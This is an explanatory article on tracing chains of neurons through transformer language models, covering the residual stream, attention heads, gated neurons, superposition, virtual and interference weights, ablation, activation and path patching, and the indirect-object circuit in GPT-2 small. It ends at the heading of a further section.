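# Tracing chains of neurons through a language model to explain a specific behaviour

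## Neurons, weights and activations in a transformer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released by Anthropic in October 2024, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first compute a representation of Texas, then use that to get the state's capital. It may also go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" because its training data included a similar sentence. Both routes produce the same word, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the model's internal computations and found evidence of both routes in the same answer.

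Tracing chains of neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the procedure a trained network carries out. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the network's parameters as the binary file. Circuit tracing is the branch that starts from one output, such as the model's score for "Austin", and works backwards through the units that contributed to it to the words of the prompt. If those units are single neurons, the result is a chain of neurons. Following such a chain requires some knowledge of the transformer, the type of network used in Claude, GPT and Llama.

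### Tokens and the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training, and from then on keeps one vector for each position in the text. The Dallas prompt, for example, has separate vectors for "capital", "Dallas" and "is". The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, that of "is".

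A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector at a position. Each adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block in layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ that of the MLP block. The running sum $r$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. To "read" from the stream is to multiply the vector by a matrix of weights (after a normalisation step that rescales it), and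 to "write" is to add the product of another such multiplication. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, and obtains a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities.

Units write to the stream by adding to it, so the final vector is the token's initial vector plus the contribution of each unit that wrote at that position. If we ignore the last normalisation, the logit for "Austin" is therefore a sum with one term for the initial vector and one for each of those units. Tracing backwards starts from these terms.

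The residual stream is hard to interpret directly. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. The stream's individual coordinates also have no particular meaning, because the model would behave the same if the whole space were rotated along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Tracing therefore usually concentrates on the units that write to the stream and read from it.

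### Attention heads

"Dallas" stands at an earlier position than "is", and the answer has to come out over "is". Something must carry information across, and attention is the only part of a transformer that does so. An attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. For position $i$, a head computes

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O z_i$$

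Here $x_j$ is the stream vector at position $j$, and the matrix $W_V$ selects what the head reads there. The numbers $A_{ij}$ are nonnegative, sum to one over $j$, and determine how much of each position goes into the mixture. $W_O$ determines where in the stream the result is written. In GPT-type models, $j$ runs only over position $i$ and earlier positions.

The numbers $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern and come from a different pair of matrices. The head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query and the vector at position $j$ by $W_K$ to get a key. The larger the dot product of the two, the larger $A_{ij}$. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head attends to (determined by $W_Q$ and $W_K$) is separable from what it copies from them (determined by $W_V$ and $W_O$). For example, if a head at "is" puts 0.9 of its attention on "Dallas", it adds $0.9\,W_O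 W_V x_{\text{Dallas}}$ to the stream at "is", whatever $x_{\text{Dallas}}$ contains by then. If earlier MLP layers have added information about Texas to that vector, the head can copy that information without copying the information about the city.

### The MLP layer and its neurons

MLP layers work within a position, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, put it, while attention layers move information between positions. An MLP layer consists of thousands of hidden units side by side, and these are the neurons. In its simplest form a neuron has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$, an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ and a nonlinear function $f$ between them:

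$$a = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution to the stream} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

The dot product is large when $x$ points in the direction of $w_{\text{in}}$, so the input vector determines which pattern the neuron responds to. The output vector determines what the neuron adds in response. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

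Llama and many other current models use a more elaborate neuron, the gated kind. Its usual form, SwiGLU, has become common in model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron by three vectors, since it has two on the input side:

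$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

$\text{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is large and negative. Suppose the gate product is 3 and the input product is 2. Then $\text{SiLU}(3) \approx 2.86$ and the activation is about 5.7. If the input product is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector rather than adding it. If the gate product is −3 and the input product is 2, the activation is only about −0.3, and the neuron has little effect. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or do nothing, whereas a gated neuron can also subtract it, so it may have quite different roles when its activation is positive and when it is negative.

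The number $a$ is the neuron's activation, measured after the nonlinearity and before the multiplication by $w_{\text{out}}$. The point of measurement matters because, as Arora and colleagues point out, the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which is a reason to study the units individually. That reason does not apply to the coordinates of the layer's output, each of which sums contributions from all the units.

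### What a single neuron responds to

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as Texas or capitals. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of small networks trained on artificial data, notes that neurons with a single meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and offers superposition as the explanation. A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction across several neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents the core of this idea as a pigeonhole argument: if there are more concepts than neurons, not every concept can have its own neuron.

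An example with two neurons and three concepts shows how superposition works. Give the concepts the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, at equal angles in the plane. The activation of the first neuron is then 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the other two, so the neuron does not correspond to a single concept. The concepts can still be recovered by taking dot products with the three directions. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the negative values. If the first and second concepts occur together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts come through at half strength. This interference arises because the concepts share neurons, and it stays low as long as they seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore names rare concepts as the natural candidates for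 superposition.

One response has been to train additional networks that re-express a layer's activity using a much larger number of rarely active units, called features. These networks include sparse autoencoders and the transcoders that Lindsey and colleagues used on the Dallas prompt. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves instead, and on a grammar test in Llama 3.1 8B they found circuits about as small as those built from features.

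### What weights show and what activations show

Weights are fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every prompt. An activation exists only while the model processes a particular prompt. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares activations to the state of a running computer program.

Weights show which connections exist. If an early neuron's output vector has a large dot product with a later neuron's input vector, the early neuron is in a position to drive the later one, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such implicit connections through the stream virtual weights. But a connection that exists may lie idle. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the strength of a link from a source unit $s$ to a target unit $t$ on a given prompt as

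$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

the source's activation times the virtual weight. With a virtual weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4, the source contributes 2 to the target's input. On a recipe for soup its activation may be 0, and then it contributes nothing, though the weight has not changed. (A gated target has two such weights for each source, one through $w_{\text{gate}}$ and one through $w_{\text{in}}$.) Superposition adds to the difficulty, because vectors packed so tightly are seldom at exact right angles, and small nonzero weights turn up between units that have nothing to do with each other. Ameisen and colleagues found weights read without activations often harder to interpret than the links on a single prompt, and they put this down to such "weight interference".

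Activations alone mislead in a different way, because two neurons may both be highly active over "Dallas" either because one drives the other or because each responds separately to the word. Finding out which requires the weights between them or an experiment. The connection between two neurons at different positions also varies with the prompt, since it runs through an attention head and scales with $A_{ij}$. Tracing therefore needs both weights and activations at every step.

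### Circuits, paired prompts and ablation

One can draw the whole computation as a graph, with a node for every unit and an arrow, or edge, wherever one unit influences another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so a neuron active at both "Dallas" and "is" appears twice. A neuron chain is a path of single neurons through a circuit, from input to output. Attention heads carry the information between token positions.

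In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define a behaviour by input-output pairs on a specific dataset. They warn that a part of a network may do very different things on different kinds of text. A circuit for state capitals in one question format may therefore not be the circuit for state capitals in general.

Much of the experimental work uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact under study. The clean prompt might name Dallas and the corrupted prompt Oakland, so that the right answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In the grammar test of Arora and colleagues the pairs are beginnings of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". The usual measure of behaviour on such a pair is the logit difference:

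$$m = \text{logit}(\text{right answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong answer})$$

Anything that raises both answers' logits equally cancels out. The measure also gives the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, which is $e^m$, so a logit difference of 2 makes the right answer about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one. A constant preference for one of the words does not cancel. If a model always gives "Austin" one point more than "Sacramento" because it is the more common word, that point raises the score on the Dallas prompt and lowers it by the same amount on the Oakland prompt, where "Sacramento" is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend datasets that contain both directions.

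To test whether a unit matters, researchers use ablation, which removes the unit's contribution by replacing its activation, and then measure $m$ again. A neuron may matter with one replacement value and not with another. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5.7 on the Dallas prompt, 1.2 on average over a large set of prompts and 0.3 on the Oakland prompt. Zero ablation simply sets it to 0, but Arora and colleagues caution that this may put the network in a state that never arises in normal use. Mean ablation sets it to 1.2, which removes what is specific to this prompt and keeps the typical level. Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, here 0.3. If that input is the corrupted prompt, the ablation removes only what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland and keeps what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the question asks for a capital.

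### Scoring a circuit

The same operation can test a whole circuit. Arora and colleagues keep the circuit $C$ intact, mean-ablate its complement $\bar{C}$ (all the other nodes) and record the logit difference, $m(C)$. Their first equation, as printed, has the circuit's own nodes ablated, but the text and the logic of the scores both call for the complement. They then do the reverse and ablate the circuit while the rest runs normally, which gives $m(\bar{C})$. Two reference points fix the scale: $m(M)$ for the untouched model and $m(\varnothing)$ for a model with every node ablated. With all four values averaged over a dataset,

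$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model and 0.5 for the fully ablated model, leaving 3.5 points to explain. The circuit alone reaches 3.3, so its faithfulness is $2.8/3.5 = 0.8$. With the circuit ablated, the rest of the model reaches 0.85, so the circuit's completeness is $0.35/3.5 = 0.1$.

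A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that remains after the circuit is removed, so, confusingly, a lower number means a more complete circuit. The two scores need not add up to 1. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the answer alone, each group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 1, because the other still produces the answer when one is removed. The entire model always scores 1 and 0, so the scores are meaningful only together with the circuit's size.

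Faithfulness can also mean agreement with what the model really computes, which a high faithfulness score does not establish. In the example, a score of 0.8 means that these nodes suffice for 80 percent of the logit difference, on this dataset and under this kind of ablation. It does not show that any of them stands for Texas. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that finding which parts of a network matter does not address what those parts compute. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues build a stand-in for the model that reproduces its outputs exactly on a given prompt, but they do not assume that it works by the same mechanism, so they perturb both and compare how each responds.

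## Reading the links between neurons from the weights

Researchers first read circuits from weights in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each of its neurons applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, so its incoming weights show everything that can drive it.

### Curves, dog heads and cars

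One family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. These curve detectors receive most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors. The network slides a small window across the image, so the link between two neurons is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Between an early and a late detector of the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve. The late neuron becomes active when the early one detects short pieces of curve all along a longer curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same line, so they inhibit the late neuron. To check this account, Olah and colleagues used it to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the artificial version behaved much like the original.

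A larger circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dog heads. It has separate neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, the two groups inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. In a third circuit, one neuron detects cars from windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Weights into and out of such polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

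### The virtual weight between two neurons

A transformer has no matrix that links neurons in one MLP layer to neurons in the next. Elhage and colleagues instead use virtual weights, which connect a neuron to every later layer.

Their formula follows from the stream being a sum. Leave out normalisation and constant bias terms for the moment. When a neuron $B$ reads the stream at some position, the vector there is

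$$r = r^{(0)} + \sum_k a_k\, w_{\text{out}}^{k} + \sum_h h$$

where $k$ runs over the neurons in earlier layers and $h$ over the outputs of the attention heads so far. $B$ takes the dot product of this vector with its input vector, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products:

$$w_{\text{in}}^{B} \cdot r = w_{\text{in}}^{B} \cdot r^{(0)} + \sum_k a_k \left(w_{\text{in}}^{B} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{k}\right) + \sum_h w_{\text{in}}^{B} \cdot h$$

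Each earlier neuron $A$ therefore has its own term, its activation times a fixed number. That number is the virtual weight:

$$V_{A \to B} = w_{\text{in}}^{B} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{A}$$

In a stream with only three dimensions, suppose neuron $A$ has the output vector $(2, 0, 1)$ and neuron $B$ has the input vector $(0.5, 1, 1)$. The virtual weight from $A$ to $B$ is $2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. On a prompt where $A$ has an activation of 3, it adds $(6, 0, 3)$ to the stream and contributes 6 to $B$'s input. If $A$ has an activation of 0, it contributes nothing.

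GPT-2 medium, a fairly small model by current standards, has 98,304 neurons in 24 layers. Because each layer can feed every later one, there are about 4.6 billion pairs of neurons to consider. If only neighbouring layers could interact, there would be about 390 million.

A virtual weight also measures only the direct effect of one neuron on another. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons remove information from the stream, because their output vectors point roughly opposite to their input vectors. Suppose such a neuron $C$ lies between $A$ and $B$, with input vector $(0.4, 0, 0.2)$ and output vector $(-2, 0, -1)$. When $A$ adds $(6, 0, 3)$, $C$ activates at 3 and adds $(-6, 0, -3)$. $B$ receives 6 from $A$ and −6 from $C$, so $A$ has no net effect on $B$, although the direct link between them is real. Someone who read only the virtual weight from $A$ to $B$ would expect $A$ to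 drive $B$.

### Links through attention heads and to output words

If $A$ is active at "Dallas" (position $j$) and $B$ at "is" (position $i$), the link has to run through an attention head, and the head's matrices come between the two neurons' vectors. The contribution to $B$ is then

$$a_A \; A_{ij} \left(w_{\text{in}}^{B} \cdot W_O W_V\, w_{\text{out}}^{A}\right)$$

The part in brackets is again a fixed number. Suppose the head copies the third coordinate of whatever it reads into the second and drops the rest. The head then turns $(2, 0, 1)$ into $(0, 1, 0)$, whose dot product with $(0.5, 1, 1)$ is 1. If $A$ is at 3, $B$ receives 2.7 when the head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Dallas" and 0.3 when it puts 0.1 there.

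Each head gives a different number for the same pair of neurons, and two heads in succession give another, calculated from a product that includes both heads' matrices. Elhage and colleagues compare this to image models, where a pair of neurons has a grid of weights, one for each relative position. In a transformer, the pair has one weight for each head. A head that always attends to the previous token would correspond exactly to one cell of the grid. The comparison is looser for most heads, because where they attend depends on the text.

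Dot products also give the links at the two ends of a chain. At the input end, the dot product of a token's initial vector with $w_{\text{in}}$ is the token's direct contribution to a neuron's input. At the output end, the unembedding matrix has one row $u_t$ for each token $t$, and a neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,(u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}})$ to that token's logit. If $B$ has $w_{\text{out}} = (1, -1, 0)$ and the rows for "Austin" and "Sacramento" are $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 2)$, each unit of $B$'s activation raises the first logit by 1 and lowers the second by 1, so the difference between them rises by 2. Apart from the final normalisation, a neuron in the last MLP layer affects the logits only in this way, but one in an earlier layer may also act through later layers.

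### Normalisation, gating and attention patterns

These formulas treat reading from the stream as a plain dot product, but a layer first normalises the vector. The type of normalisation used in GPT-2 subtracts the mean, divides by a measure of the vector's spread, and applies learned scales and offsets. Elhage and colleagues point out that all of these steps except the division are fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division depends on the prompt. If the factor is 4, $A$'s contribution of 6 reaches $B$ as 1.5. If other units have written more to the stream and the factor is 8, it reaches $B$ as 0.75. All the contributions to $B$ at one position are divided by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Comparing links that end in different layers is harder, because each layer divides by its own factor.

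$B$ responds nonlinearly to its input. If $B$ is a ReLU neuron and the other contributions to its input add up to −10, another 1.5 from $A$ doesn't change its activation. Gated neurons are more complicated because $A$ has one virtual weight into the input product and another into the gate product. Suppose these weights are 2 and −1 and, ignoring normalisation, $A$ has an activation of 3. $A$ then adds 6 to the input product and subtracts 3 from the gate product. If the other units contribute 4 to the gate product and 1 to the input product, $A$ raises $B$'s activation from about 3.9 to 5.1. If they contribute 1 to each, $A$ lowers it from about 0.7 to −1.7. The same two weights can therefore excite $B$ on one prompt and inhibit it on another.

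The formula for a link through a head takes the attention pattern as given, so it misses the influence a neuron can have on a later one by changing where the head attends. That influence runs through $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which multiply the vectors at two positions together. The effect of a neuron at one position therefore depends on what the stream holds at the other, and no single number describes it for all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt and accept that their graphs omit this influence. In one of their examples, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" appears to have almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

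### Interference weights

Superposition also creates many virtual weights that do nothing useful, called interference weights. In the example of three concepts sharing two neurons, the directions for any two concepts had a dot product of −0.5. A unit that writes the first concept and a unit that reads the second therefore have a virtual weight of −0.5 between them, even if the two concepts are unrelated and never occur together.

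Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced interference weights in small networks where the right answer is known. One network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained network also had many connections between different features, which are the interference weights. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights in the two copies were unrelated. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. They call the note very preliminary and ask readers to hold all its claims with low confidence.

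It also leaves open what counts as interference. We could compare each weight with the weight an ideal, uncompressed network would have, or remove the weight and measure whether the model's predictions get worse. The second test is easier to apply to a real language model, because nobody knows the ideal weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies it to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The transformer has no normalisation, so every path is a fixed product of matrices. It can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token of "ACETYLCHOLIN" is "IN", and the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", a fragment that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, although other paths usually outweigh it. An error in identifying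 features cannot explain this example, because the path runs directly from an input token to an output token, without neurons or learned features.

Large weights can be useful or misleading, and you can't tell which from their size alone. In the same model, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest virtual weights to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are useful.

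### Weighting links by co-activation

A collection of links meant to hold for all prompts, rather than for one, goes by the name of global weights. Ameisen and colleagues tried to build one for transcoder features, the learned substitutes for neurons, by combining each virtual weight with a record of how often its two ends fire together. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ their preferred score is

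$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\, a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large amount of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with the moments when the target is strongly active counting for more. If two features never fire together, it is zero and the link disappears, however large the virtual weight.

One feature in an 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Many of its largest raw virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. After reweighting, many more of the top links made sense, and the sensible links from the raw list, such as the one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

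The score can also rank a small virtual weight above a much larger one. A weight of 0.1 scores 4 if the source has an activation of 40 whenever the target fires, which is higher than the score for a weight of 2 whose source has an average activation of 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues found extremely small virtual weights with strong scores, and they conclude that the method does considerably more than remove interference. Another fault is that effective inhibitory links score low, because a source that keeps its target switched off seldom fires at the same time as the target. The score also omits links through attention heads. The formula would need changing for gated neurons, because their activations can be positive or negative and the average in the denominator may be close to zero.

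Restricting the subject matter worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most links among these features were interpretable from the virtual weights alone. Features for single operands fed features that acted as small lookup tables, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These fed features for the sum. The restriction removes most interference because it excludes unrelated features, such as those for frisbee or French, but the result describes only addition.

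Turner and colleagues examined how far one could get without such a restriction in their one-layer model. Its 2.9 million parameters become 331 million virtual weights when written out as links between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each weight by how much it moves the model's output probabilities on real text. This demoted the "utions" link to about a thousandth of the score of the strongest links from "IN". Removing the 70 percent of weights with the lowest scores raised the model's prediction loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Removing 99 percent, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly hurt performance.

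Most of the clutter can be removed, but far too many weights remain to read. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped the model at least slightly on average. By one estimate, preserving 90 percent of the total benefit would require keeping 2.4 percent of the weights, which is still 8 million for a model with a single layer. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would reduce this number much, and suspect that the model needs to be described in different units. Other researchers have tried training models to have very few connections from the start.

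### Types of neuron found from weights

Weights have been more useful for finding out what kinds of neuron exist than for tracing whole circuits. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had made little progress with MLP neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) began with neurons that reappear when the same model is retrained, because they thought these were more likely to have a single clear meaning. They ran five copies of GPT-2, trained from different random starts, on 100 million tokens of text and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in all five. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3 percent) passed the threshold, as did about 4 percent in GPT-2 small.

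After comparing neurons by their activations, Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to find out what neurons do to the rest of the model. Many neurons in the later layers raise the logits of a coherent set of words, such as second-person pronouns. Others, usually in even later layers, lower the logits of such a set. One of these reduces the probability of years, meaning any number between 1700 and 2050. These roles can be seen in the dot products of a neuron's output vector with the unembedding, where a small group of related words has values far from the rest.

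A smaller group of neurons uses the final normalisation to change how confident the model is without favouring any particular word. If a neuron writes a large vector in a direction that the unembedding hardly reads, it adds almost nothing to any logit directly, but it increases the factor by which the normalisation divides everything else. Doubling that factor would reduce a logit difference of 2 to 1, and the right answer would go from 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one to 2.7 times. A table of the neuron's virtual weights to the output words would show almost none of this effect.

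Another group of neurons controls how much an attention head attends to the first token of the text. A head that puts most of its attention there adds little to the stream, so these neurons in effect switch heads on and off. Their influence runs through $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it normally can't be described by a fixed weight. The first token is an exception if every text begins with the same marker. Nothing comes before the marker, so the stream at that position is identical on every prompt, and the key computed from it is constant.

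*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such recurring neurons through training, again in five GPT-2 models. The neurons appeared early, and over 80 percent were still universal at the next stage examined. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse, which supports the view that they matter but doesn't test the links between them.

All of this applies to a 2019 architecture with ungated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze later studied gated neurons by comparing each neuron's input vectors with its output vector. Some neurons strengthen a direction already in the stream, and others weaken it, like the clearing neurons that Elhage and colleagues had suspected. Strengthening was more common in the early and middle layers, and weakening in the late ones. The gate also makes the older labels less reliable. In GPT-2 a neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so an output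 vector that favours years will nearly always promote years. In a gated neuron the same output vector may promote years on one prompt and suppress them on another, and you have to run the model to find out which.

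## Testing a link by swapping activations

Weights and activations together give the strength of a link on a prompt, but not its effect on the answer. A strong link may make no difference because another unit cancels it, or because nothing later depends on the result. To test the effect, researchers change one activation during a run and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, the new value comes from a run on another prompt.

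Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The clean run supplies the activations to store, and the corrupted run supplies a baseline. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, except that one unit (a neuron, an attention head or a whole MLP layer) takes its stored value from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the unit's activation contains information on which the answer depends. With $m$ as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in all three runs, the size of the effect is

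$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one. A patch that raises $m$ to 0 has an effect of 0.5, and one that restores it to 3 has an effect of 1.

The difference between the two prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from the same sentence in Italian locates the units that represent the language, while swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark.

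### From one unit to one link

Activation patching measures a unit's total effect through all paths, because a changed activation affects everything computed from it. For example, the clearing neuron $C$ described earlier removes what neuron $A$ has written to the stream. On the clean prompt, $A$ has an activation of 3, and $B$ receives 6 from $A$ and −6 from $C$. If $A$ has an activation of 0 on the corrupted prompt and we patch that value into the clean run, $C$ also drops to 0. Their combined contribution to $B$ stays at 0, so the patch has no effect on $B$ even though $A$ has a strong direct link to it.

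Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to test such links separately. For a chosen sender and receiver, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and store all activations.
2. Start another run on the clean prompt. Give the sender its corrupted value, and hold the units on all other routes at their clean values.
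3. Compute what the receiver's value would be under these conditions, and store it.
4. Run the clean prompt once more and insert only the receiver's new value. Let everything after the receiver respond normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the original clean run.

In the example, step 2 holds $C$ at 3 while $A$ goes to 0, so $B$'s input falls from 0 to −6, which is the direct effect. If we send the change only along the route through $C$, $B$'s input rises to 6. The two effects cancel in ordinary activation patching.

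When the receiver is an attention head, path patching can change its query, key or value alone, so it can test whether one head changes where another attends. Fixed virtual weights don't capture this influence. Wang and colleagues held only attention heads fixed in step 2 and recomputed the MLP layers, so a "direct" link between two heads in their results may pass through MLP neurons. Testing a link between two neurons requires holding the other neurons fixed too.

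The search for a circuit works backwards from the output, which is the first receiver. Every unit is a possible sender. Senders with a large effect on the receiver become the receivers in the next round, and the search continues until it reaches the input words.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues first used this search on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model had to continue prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, so none was clearly the answer.

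With the output as receiver, the logit difference fell sharply when heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head number, counted from zero) took their corrupted values. From the last word, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. Two negative name movers lower the logit of the names they attend to.

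The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A search with their queries as the receivers found four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject). These attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first one. Another search found the heads that provide their input. Three duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Four induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", and rely on two previous-token heads that copy information about each word to the next position. From input to output, the circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the remaining name. Eight backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail, bring the total to 26.

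Wang and colleagues also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They replaced the outputs of these heads with those from prompts in which the position of the repeated name, the name itself or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$m \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 if the signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is unrelated. With both signals inverted the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The name movers thus avoid "John" mainly because of where the name stood.

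The circuit kept 87 percent of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it. In a harder test for completeness, they removed the same group of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the remaining logit differences. These were similar when they removed random groups or whole types of head. But a search for the groups with the largest gap found some as high as 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. It also contains no MLP layers. GPT-2 small could usually still do the task with any one MLP layer removed, except the first, but it failed when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

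If the circuit works by detecting repetition, a second mention of "Mary" should make the model more likely to choose "John" by mistake. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" did cause the model to prefer "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence mentioned John instead.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium, with small differences. They then traced the circuit for a task in which the model must name the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 most important heads for that task, 25 also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. The inhibition heads were active but sent a noisy signal. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent.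 Success on a second task is better evidence for the roles of these heads than a high score on the original sentences. Researchers still use the original task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

### The greater-than circuit

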